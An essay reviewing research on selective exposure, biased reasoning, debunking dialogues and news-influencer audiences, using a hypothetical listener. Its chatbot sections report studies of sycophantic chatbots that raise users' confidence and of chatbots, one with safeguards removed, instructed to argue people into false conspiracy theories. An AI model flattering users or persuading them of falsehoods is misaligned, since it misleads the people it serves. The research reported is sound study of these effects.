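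Positive tests work well when what they are meant to explain is rare. They fail in Wason's puzzle because the hidden rule is so broad that every triplet fitting a narrower guess also fits the rule. Suppose Joan thinks her host has a gift for forecasting inflation, and she checks his forecasts for one year. This is a good test if most forecasters got that year wrong. If nearly all of them got it right, she would learn more by checking a forecaster she considers hopeless.

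The problem gets worse when somebody else picks examples to suit the guess. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of the puzzle in which the rule was "three even numbers". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and saw a new triplet from a chatbot. When the chatbot chose triplets that fitted the guess, 8% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by about 10 points. When the triplets were random even numbers, 30% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. Batista and Griffiths also proved that a perfectly logical person would grow surer of a wrong guess if she mistook the chosen examples for a fair sample. A host who covers only the stories that fit his listeners' theories puts Joan in the same position.

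### Judging mixed evidence

A preference for agreeable material can survive even when people read both sides. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters varied between students which method went with which result.

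Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it had used. After reading both studies, each group said it held its original view more strongly.

Part of this response is reasonable. Suppose a supporter is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks each study had a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. The studies contradict each other, so exactly one is right, and she can be 80% sure it is the one she agrees with. But this pair of results was equally likely whether or not the death penalty deters murder (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases), so she should remain 80% confident. An opponent who starts at 20% should stay there too. Each can reasonably keep favoring the study they agree with, but neither has a reason to move further from the other's view.

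Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students to report how far their own views had shifted, so the evidence that those views moved apart is weaker than the evidence that the students judged the studies unequally. Someone who has spent half an hour finding fault with the other side may feel more certain and say so without having changed much.

### How strong the preference is

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of selective exposure, with just under 8,000 participants in 300 groups. In a typical study, participants gave an opinion or made a decision, such as whether to extend a shop manager's contract. They then chose from a list of articles, half supporting their position and half opposing it, and the researcher recorded their choices. In an early example, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more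 in a child's development and could then hear a speech for either view. Most chose the speech they agreed with.

The average effect size was 0.36, between small and medium. Hart and colleagues converted this into an odds ratio of 1.92 and wrote that people are almost twice as likely to select agreeable material. If people must choose one of two articles, a ratio of 1.92 means about 66% choose the agreeable one. If they can choose as many as they like, it could mean they choose 58% of the agreeable articles and 42% of the disagreeable ones, or about seven for every five. Either way, people also chose plenty of opposing material.

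Groups differed widely around this average, and some preferred opposing material. The table compares conditions within studies that tested more than one, so differences in method between studies don't distort the comparison. A negative number means a preference for opposing material.

| Condition | Effect size | Compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue touches people's values | 0.80 | Issue doesn't | 0.33 |
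| Closed-minded people | 0.69 | Open-minded people | 0.11 |
| Agreeable material from experts | 0.55 | From novices or peers | −0.01 |
| Low confidence in own view | 0.53 | High confidence | 0.19 |
| Strong commitment to own view | 0.43 | Weak commitment | 0.15 |
| Agreeable material more useful for a task | 0.54 | Disagreeable material more useful | −0.39 |

Each figure in the first three rows comes from only six or eight groups, and the difference for confidence was marginal in a stricter analysis that let the true effect vary from study to study. Most of the pattern fits the idea that people protect views they care about and feel unable to defend. If so, Joan would avoid critics more on immigration than on heart drugs, unless she has committed herself to a view of the drug by arguing about it with friends.

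People will also listen to opposing arguments they expect to refute easily. In a 1969 experiment that Hart and colleagues included in their meta-analysis, participants preferred agreeable messages when all the messages came from experts, but leaned towards opposing ones when they came from novices. So a listener who chooses to hear a critic of a favourite commentator may well choose a weak one.

Hart and colleagues took the reversal in the last row as a sign that people also want to be accurate. But in nine of the eleven groups behind it, participants either expected to debate the issue or had to argue for the side they opposed. They needed the other side's arguments for a practical purpose, and a debater can study an opponent's case thoroughly without ever considering that it might be right. The result still suggests that Joan might read a good cardiologist if she had promised to explain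 the cardiologist's case to her brother on Sunday.

The evidence is weak that hearing a challenger sends people back to agreeable material, which could make regular listening to challengers backfire. Across all the studies, the preference for agreeable material was no stronger in groups that had just been challenged (0.27) than in groups that had been neither challenged nor supported (0.38). It was weakest in groups that had just been supported (0.16), but studies that compared these conditions directly found no clear difference.

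University students made up 84% of the groups. The few groups drawn from outside schools and universities, or from a mixture, showed a stronger preference (0.66). The effect was also larger for political issues (0.46) than for business decisions (0.20). The average of 0.36 may therefore be too low for adults choosing political podcasts.

### Before and after making up one's mind

Later experiments found that people preferred agreeable material only after they had made a decision. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers’ information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013), participants decided whether to buy a camera and whether to stay at a hotel. They moved a slider to show which way they were leaning and then chose customer reviews to read. In three experiments, they showed no preference before deciding for reviews that matched their leaning, and they said they were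 aiming for a balance of good and bad ones.

Participants read the reviews less evenly than they chose them. Both before and after the decision, they interpreted the reviews as favouring the option they already preferred. Some other researchers had found that people preferred agreeable material before the final decision, but they had usually asked for a "preliminary decision" first, which may be enough to commit people. Most buyers also care less about cameras than about politics, so the result may not extend to commentators. If it does, Joan should look for a critic while she is still unsure about an episode, before she has told anyone what she thinks of it. She would still tend to read the critic in the host's favour.

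### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

A person who plays only her favourite podcast may be drawn to agreement, put off by disagreement, or both. The difference matters for the remedy, because someone who merely enjoys agreement might be willing to hear a challenger too. Most of the studies that Hart and colleagues combined can't separate the two motives, because choosing more agreeable material usually meant choosing less opposing material.

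Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, tried to separate readers' attraction to agreeable material from their avoidance of challenging material. The study used 727 readers of two partisan American websites, AlterNet on the left and WorldNetDaily on the right. Each reader chose an issue, such as gay marriage, and saw headlines and short excerpts from five current news stories. Readers ticked the stories they wanted to read, rated how much each story would support or challenge their opinion, and then had 15 minutes to read while software timed them.

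Readers were much more likely to tick stories they expected to support their views. The odds of ticking a story rose about sevenfold from the lowest to the highest support rating, but fell by only about 40% from the lowest to the highest challenge rating, a drop that could be due to chance. With other factors held constant, readers also spent about twice as long on the most challenging stories as on the least challenging ones.

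Garrett saw the extra time as a willingness to engage with other views, but readers may have spent it looking for flaws, as Lord, Ross and Lepper's work would predict. The readers also rated the stories after ticking them, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices. Nobody assigned them stories at random, so the study was more a record of behaviour under controlled conditions than a true experiment.

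Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, found what looked like a much stronger aversion. They offered 202 Americans a choice between entering a draw for $10 by reading eight statements against their own view of same-sex marriage and entering a draw for $7 by reading eight statements on their own side. Sixty-three percent chose the $7 draw, as did 62% of the 245 people in a repeat of the study. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage chose it about equally often.

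Participants gave up very little money. Frimer and colleagues didn't tell them the odds of winning, but if one person in 200 won, the chance at an extra $3 was worth a cent and a half. The study also had no neutral reading to choose, as Frimer and colleagues acknowledged, so participants might have given up the money because they liked reading their own side's arguments rather than to avoid the other side's.

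A later study by the same team used undecided voters as a better baseline. Before the 2015 Canadian election, voters rated how much they would like to hear supporters of the left-wing and right-wing parties explain themselves. Left-wing voters were more interested than undecided voters in hearing their own side (d = 0.74) and less interested in hearing the other (d = −0.65). Conservative voters were also more interested in hearing their own side (d = 0.71), but they weren't clearly less interested in hearing their opponents (d = −0.22). The study had only 41 left-wing and 28 conservative voters, so this difference between the two groups may not be real.

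Garrett's readers and Frimer's participants also faced different choices. Garrett's readers could tick as many news stories as they liked, and a news story usually contains something for each side. Frimer's participants had to choose between two sets of one-sided statements. Garrett expected people to take the friendly source if they had to choose between one that almost always supported them and one that almost always opposed them. Choosing between a favourite host's podcast and a rival's is that kind of choice, so Joan is more likely to hear the cardiologist out as a guest on a programme she already enjoys, or in an article that also quotes her host, than on the cardiologist's own show.

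### How unpleasant the other side turns out to be

Researchers haven't settled why people avoid opposing views. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, but Kiil notes in *Looking for relief* that direct tests of it are very rare and have mostly not supported it. Minson and Dorison compare it with two alternatives. One is that people dislike the mental effort. The other is that people assume they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be ignorant or biased and find that person annoying to listen to. Minson and Dorison judge the evidence strongest for this second alternative.

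People seem to expect opposing views to cause them more discomfort than they do. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, ran five studies with 2,455 people. Hillary Clinton's voters overestimated how bad they would feel watching Donald Trump's inaugural address and reading statements by Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans both made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party. People made these mistakes because they underestimated how much they would agree with what their opponents said.

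In the last two studies, correcting these forecasts reduced selective exposure by 24% to 34%. If that applied to someone who picks the agreeable item 66% of the time, and selective exposure means the excess over an even split, she would then pick it about 60% to 62% of the time. This is a useful gain for such an easy correction, but most of the preference remains. A senator's speech is fairly polite, while a rival podcaster who mocks Joan's host might be as unpleasant as she fears.

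The finding removes one excuse for putting off listening to a challenger. Someone who never listens to the other side can't discover that she overestimated how unpleasant it would be, so the mistake tends to persist. Joan could write down how annoying she expects an hour with the cardiologist to be, listen, and compare. She would learn about her feelings and nothing about the heart drug, but she might find the second hour easier to start.

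### Chatbots that agree and disagree

Chatbots let researchers give people a partner that argues either side. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people hold short conversations about subjects such as gun control. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and judged those chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that in the first experiment, the agreeing chatbot made people about 4 percentage points more certain and 2.7 points more extreme than people who had chatted about cats and dogs. The disagreeing one made them 2.3 points less extreme and also less certain. One-sided facts caused the shifts in opinion, while praise mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. Agreeable chatbots don't always push people apart, though.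 Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest a sum of money. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for each person's first inclination than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone, probably because the chatbot still gave them information they lacked. A more flattering version brought them together less, and they found it less useful and enjoyable. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the disagreeing chatbot made people less certain on average even though they called it highly biased, so Joan may complain that the cardiologist's programme is biased and still be a little less sure of her host.

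## Controlled experiments on hearing or imagining the opposing case

Joan may finally play the cardiologist's programme and learn nothing from it, because people tend to interpret evidence in favour of the side they already prefer. Experimenters have tested when encountering the opposing case does change minds, with challengers ranging from an imagined opponent to a chatbot that answers each person's own reasons.

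### Imagining the opposite result

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the finding that supporters and opponents of the death penalty each rate the study that agrees with them as the better one. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had found the opposite. Asking for objectivity did little, but asking about the opposite result greatly reduced the bias.

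A second experiment tested how people form impressions of personality. People trying to find out whether a stranger is an extravert tend to ask questions that would make almost anyone sound like one, such as how the stranger would liven up a party. Considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair. It helped both when the experimenters told participants to do it and when the materials brought the opposite possibility to mind.

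The difference makes sense if biased people already believe they are being fair, because telling them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do. Asking about the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make. Joan could ask whether she would have thought the host's favourite trial was so well designed if it had shown that the heart drug works.

The two experiments had only 150 participants in total, and later researchers have mostly tried the technique on other biases. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it in 2000 on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just heard. Car experts who listed arguments against a suggested price for a used car were less influenced by that price. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, people trained to think in opposites were more likely to find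 the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6.

The benefit can be modest. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* examined people who rated a supplier after seeing a high score for its past work, a position close to Joan's when she hears a new claim from a host with one good forecast. Considering the opposite lowered some of their ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged. Their stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 74% to 68%.

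*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways that considering the opposite might work. People may settle midway between their first view and the alternative, or the alternative may make them less certain and push them towards the middle of the scale. Neither involves finding out which side is right. If Joan moves halfway towards 0.5 whenever she considers the opposite, her credence in the host's claim about the drug falls from 0.7 to 0.6, which is an improvement if the claim is false. But her credence that smoking causes cancer also falls, from 0.95 to about 0.73. The technique is therefore safest for beliefs that people hold on thin evidence.

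It also depends on what the person can imagine. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, 251 people formed opinions from a research study and then learned that the experimenters had invented it. Some had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis. Others read three supplied arguments and had time to think about them. Both methods moved opinions back towards where they had started, but the supplied arguments worked much better and took less effort. Joan has never read a trial of the heart drug, so she will be poor at imagining what a cardiologist would say.

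### Stating the other side's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of how well someone can imagine an opponent's views. *The Ideological Turing Test*, a post on his blog Bet On It, adapts the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can describe what conservatives think but conservatives can't describe what liberals think. Caplan proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was the impostor. Krugman would then face the same test among libertarians.

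According to Econlib, the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Singer and Frank Lemons asked students in 1972 to write statements that a typical supporter or opponent of the Vietnam War would endorse. Other students then said whether they agreed with the statements meant to represent their own side. Both camps rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by their own side, mostly because the opponents' statements were too extreme.

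Partisans have done better in recent tests. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment with 1,648 people. Democrats and Republicans each wrote about 100 words explaining why they belonged to their own party, or writing as if they belonged to the other one. Readers could not reliably tell the impostors from the real partisans.

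Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, recruited 1,200 people in Britain, 200 from each side of three disputed topics. Participants gave reasons for both sides, and people from the opposing side rated how much they agreed with those reasons. A participant passed if opponents agreed with the participant's reasons for the opposing view at least as much as with reasons given by people who held that view. Many passed, and those who did were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. The study can't show whether understanding opponents made participants think better of them or whether people who already respected their opponents had listened to them more carefully.

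Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, assigned 203 participants to argue for their own view or the opposite one, either in a debate or in writing. Arguing the opposite side reduced hostility towards people who held it and shifted participants' own positions, though some of these changes lasted longer than others.

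The test is a useful check on whether Joan has understood a challenger, because the challenger's allies mark it and she can't pass by refuting a weak version of the case. It doesn't check whether the case is true. Explaining in a hundred words why someone votes Republican is also easier than explaining why cardiologists trust a trial. If cardiologists didn't recognise their view in Joan's explanation, she would at least know that the host's summary of "what doctors will tell you" had misled her.

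### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Mill thought that people should hear objections from those who believe them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in 2001 by keeping the objections the same and changing only whether the objector meant them. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive and saw arguments that the experimenters had written in advance and attributed to three fellow group members. Two members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for a high amount because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

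Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. Sincere dissent tends to make people consider a case from several sides, but those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view. Hearing a devil's advocate may have reassured them that someone had dealt with the objections.

A follow-up measured the number and quality of solutions people produced to a problem. It compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one who privately held the view they argued, one who privately rejected it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. So believing the case wasn't enough when everyone knew the challenger was playing a role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone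 who is pretending. A devil's advocate has no position to defend or be persuaded out of.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking information that favoured their preferred option, partly because groups whose members all agreed felt more confident.

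But in the groups with a real minority, one person had doubted the majority's choice from the start and could ask for different information, so the result doesn't show how much a sincere dissenter changes the mind of a convinced listener. Nemeth's first experiment is better evidence on that question, because the participant's companions and their arguments stayed the same, but it measured thoughts rather than correct decisions.

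In a later experiment, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used a task that did have a correct answer. They asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and nobody could identify the best candidate without pooling them. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when every member had started with a wrong choice. Joan could therefore gain from hearing a critic who is also mistaken, as long as the disagreement brings out facts that neither of them would otherwise have mentioned.

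These were conversations among equals, whereas a podcast host controls the questions and can have the last word after a dissenting guest has left. Joan can tell that the disagreement is sincere, but she can't join in.

### A challenger that replies to the listener's reasons

Ordinary rebuttals often miss what a particular person believes. Joan might doubt the heart drug because of one trial's side effects, while a general article answers a worry about drug companies. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used a chatbot to tailor rebuttals to each person. Their 2,190 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. The chatbot then argued against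 their evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with it about a neutral topic.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, an effect size of 1.15. Just over 27% of treated participants dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. A second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points (0.79). The effect sizes look very large partly because everyone had to start above the midpoint, which narrowed the spread of scores used to calculate them. A difference of 12 to 17 points is still large for an eight-minute treatment, though most believers leaned towards their theory even afterwards.

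Participants in the first experiment rated their belief again after ten days and two months, and the reduction had not faded. Even if the 14% who didn't come back had returned to their original belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell, by about 3 points. The chatbot reduced belief less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have since applied the method to beliefs with centuries of prejudice behind them.

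These results are evidence against the idea that people hold such beliefs only because they want to. They also partly support Mercier, who expects people to change their minds when they can argue back. But the participants were paid to take a survey and hadn't sought out a debunker. Someone who has listened to a trusted host for three years may be less willing to start a conversation with one.

### Why the conversations work

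The chatbot reduced belief mainly by presenting facts. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The chatbot reduced belief even when it announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when participants had to debate it, when it offered information without trying to persuade and when it kept its answers short. It failed only when the experimenters told it to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for and weigh evidence against a favoured belief, changed their minds more.

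The speaker's identity seems to matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief fell by about the same amount in both groups. The drop was 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience. The smaller figure is the better guide for Joan, since a claim that a drug doesn't work need not involve a conspiracy. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, disagree about whether the speaker matters. They concluded that chatbots succeed with health conspiracy theories "despite being perceived as AI", so a human with the same facts might do better.

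Planting distrust beforehand has a clearer effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to a chatbot about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, leaving most of it intact, and people who had read the warning pushed back more. The warning is a short version of what a host does when he says that drug companies pay cardiologists, and the result fits Nguyen's account of echo chambers. But a single message is much weaker than years of a trusted voice repeating the same charge, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect would survive in a real echo chamber.

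### New events and lasting skills

Chatbots might do worse when the facts are not yet known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first and 1,042 in the second, believed in some conspiracy behind the event. Compared with an unrelated chat, discussing the conspiracy with a chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points in each experiment (effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.37), roughly half the reduction in the 2024 study.

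Talking with the chatbot also beat reading a list of the known facts, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk, so the exchange had some effect beyond the information itself. When the chatbot had almost nothing to say about the man who shot at Trump, it relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait, asking what would change their minds and stressing the importance of credible sources. This suggests that when the host explains a war that started last week, a challenger can help Joan by showing her that nobody knows yet, even if the challenger can't offer a better account.

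The benefit carried over only partly to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. Compared with other participants, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden. After Kirk's death, the researchers asked participants about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no difference to their suspicions about it. It did reduce their general inclination to believe in conspiracies by about 3 points, an effect size of 0.14.

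People may also come to rely on the challenger. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with a chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average. On new items they judged alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. There was no comparison group without the chatbot, so boredom may explain some of the decline, and each unaided session had only four new items. Still, the results give no sign that regular correction taught people to spot false stories themselves.

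### The same method in the service of falsehood

A challenger who can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued, on the 100-point scale.

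| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to mislead. It usually argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points.

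Participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory higher for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. Accurate individual sentences also gave them little protection. In the quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o that contained the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, because true facts can mislead when someone selects them and leaves out the context.

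The experiment gives some support to Scott Alexander's policy of not trusting the feeling of being convinced. On average, a small shift in a participant's belief was no evidence of whether the argument was right, and a large shift was only slightly more informative. In the first of the four experiments, the chatbot shifted 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If the two kinds of chatbot were equally common and all the theories were false, the odds that a chatbot causing a shift that large was telling the truth would be about 2.3 to 1.

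In a second conversation, people learned that the chatbot had misled them and why its false claims were wrong. Their belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, from the people who had arranged the deception. Nobody is obliged to correct the medical episode for Joan, and the host is unlikely to do so.

The participants began unsure, with an average belief of 55. Joan also had no firm opinion about the heart drug when she first heard that it doesn't work. Whichever side reached her first with many plausible facts could probably have moved her, so hearing one persuasive challenger every month might only replace the host's errors with the challenger's.

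*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. They heard either one AI adviser arguing for a single answer or two arguing for opposite answers. With two advisers, people's judgements were about 10% more accurate than with one, they switched less often from a right answer to a wrong one, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Sceptics gained less than people with mainstream views. If Joan can't tell whether a challenger is honest, she should choose a programme where the host and the cardiologist answer each other over one where either speaks alone.

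### Forecasters who keep revising

These experiments change one belief at a time, whereas people in forecasting tournaments revise their beliefs for months and then find out who was right. From 2011, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasters gave probabilities for questions such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and could change them as often as they liked.

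The organisers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averaged the scores over the life of the question. Lower scores are better. Suppose Joan and her brother both start by giving a probability of 0.8 that interest rates will rise within six months, and rates don't rise. Joan follows the news and gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1 in successive months, for an average of 0.30. Her brother stays at 0.8 for five months and then drops to 0.1, for an average of 0.54.

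*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. How often people updated their forecasts was among the best predictors of accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for their scores on actively open-minded thinking. Those scores come from a questionnaire about whether people weigh opposing evidence, whereas the record of updates shows whether they came back to the question at all.

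In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) separated how often forecasters updated from how much they moved each time, using more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions over four years. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The less accurate ones tended to re-enter their first judgement or make rare, large revisions. Weak news has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it justifies only a small change. If a report on wages is three-quarters as likely when rates will rise as when they won't, Joan's credence that they will rise should fall from 0.80 to 0.75. Someone who never checks for such news has to make the whole correction at once, often late.

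This evidence is correlational, and frequent updating could be a sign of skill rather than a cause of it. Frequent updaters knew more, scored higher on open-mindedness and looked up more information. Forecasters who revise near the deadline also benefit from later news, which would make the question easier for anyone. In the closest thing to an experiment, the organisers gave randomly chosen forecasters a short course in probabilistic reasoning. It improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, and Atanasov and colleagues found that the trained forecasters did better partly because they made smaller revisions. But the organisers randomised the training, not the size of the revisions, so something else the course taught could explain both the smaller revisions and the better accuracy.

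The forecasters were also unusual. They volunteered, knew more about politics than most people, and answered questions that would be resolved by a fixed date. Joan could copy them on inflation by writing down a probability each month and scoring it when the figures appear. She can't do this for the heart drug, and the tournaments don't show that frequent revision improves beliefs that are never checked against an outcome.

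### When checking makes things worse

If Joan looked things up herself instead of hearing a challenger, she might become more likely to believe a false claim. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Kevin Aslett and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on searching online to check news. In the first, people judged news articles published within about the previous two days, including some that professional fact-checkers had found false or misleading. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to search online before judging, and those people were 19% more likely than the rest to rate a false article as true.

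In another experiment, people judged an article, then searched online and judged it again. About 18% of those who had correctly called a false article false now called it true, while about 6% of those who had believed it now called it false. Searching also increased belief in false articles that were months old. It increased belief in true stories from little-known sources too, but it made people more likely to believe articles in general rather than better at telling true from false.

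The researchers recorded some participants' searches with a browser extension and found that the increase in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. When a false story is new, the outlets repeating it may be the only ones covering it. A searcher may then take several copies of one claim for independent evidence, the mistake Goldman warned against.

Searching and talking to the debunking chatbot both gave people more information, but only the chatbot had instructions to find evidence against the belief and answer the person's reasons. It could also say that no evidence existed, while a search engine lists whatever pages match the words. People who searched for an article's own headline or web address were more likely to get unreliable results. Joan would do better to search for trials of the heart drug by name than for the title of the host's episode,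 which will lead her mostly to people who liked it.

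## Surveys of audiences and records of commentators' accuracy

### Who follows commentators, and why

Joan chose her host and has listened to him for three years, which is fairly unusual among people who follow commentators online. According to Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet*, 21% of American adults regularly got news from influencers on social media in August 2025, the same share as a year earlier. Pew described influencers as people with large social media followings who often post about news or about political or social issues. Adults under 30 were far more likely than those aged 65 or over to get news this way (38% against 8%), while Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. Among adults who regularly got news from influencers, 69% said they mostly came across it by chance. The 31% who sought it out make up 6% to 7% of all adults.

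Pew also asked these people why they got news from influencers.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help understanding current events and civic issues | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Quick reporting on breaking news | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| A feeling of authenticity | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Different information from other sources | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Matching opinions or values | 39% | 41% | 20% |
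| Entertainment | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| A feeling of connection | 23% | 39% | 37% |

Pew didn't offer "they are usually right" as a reason, so the survey doesn't show how many people had thought about accuracy. The answers give some support to Mercier's view that audiences mostly pick commentators who justify what they already think, since 80% called matching opinions at least a minor reason. Among people aged 50 and over, 52% called it a major reason, compared with 35% of younger people. The true shares could be higher, because people usually favour agreeable information without noticing. If an explanation fits Joan's opinions, she will probably also feel that it helps her understand events.

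Parasocial relationships may matter to more people than the 23% who chose connection. Forty-nine percent chose authenticity, which Pew explained as influencers seeming to be their true selves, and a listener can hardly judge that about a stranger unless she feels she knows him.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 countries for its *Digital News Report 2026*. Of these, 27% had come across news in the previous week from creators who concentrate on news. Counting gamers, comedians and others who only sometimes discuss current affairs raises the share to 46%. Of those who used news creators, 47% said that creators met most or all of their news needs, or 13% of everyone surveyed. Only about 3% of everyone surveyed said creators met all of their needs, and even they may have seen other news.

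People who used creators were also more likely than the general public to use established online news brands. So most of them hear other voices and aren't in an epistemic bubble. They could still be in an echo chamber if a favourite creator has taught them to distrust those voices.

### Why users and the public disagree about creators

The Reuters Institute asked people to score creators and traditional media on eight qualities, according to InPublishing. The general public found creators more entertaining but less trustworthy and less impartial. People who used creators rated them above traditional media on all eight qualities.

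Both results can be true because users are a minority. Suppose 27 of every 100 people use creators, and 20 of those 27 trust creators more than traditional media. If 15 of the other 73 also do, then about three-quarters of users trust creators more, but only 35% of the public does.

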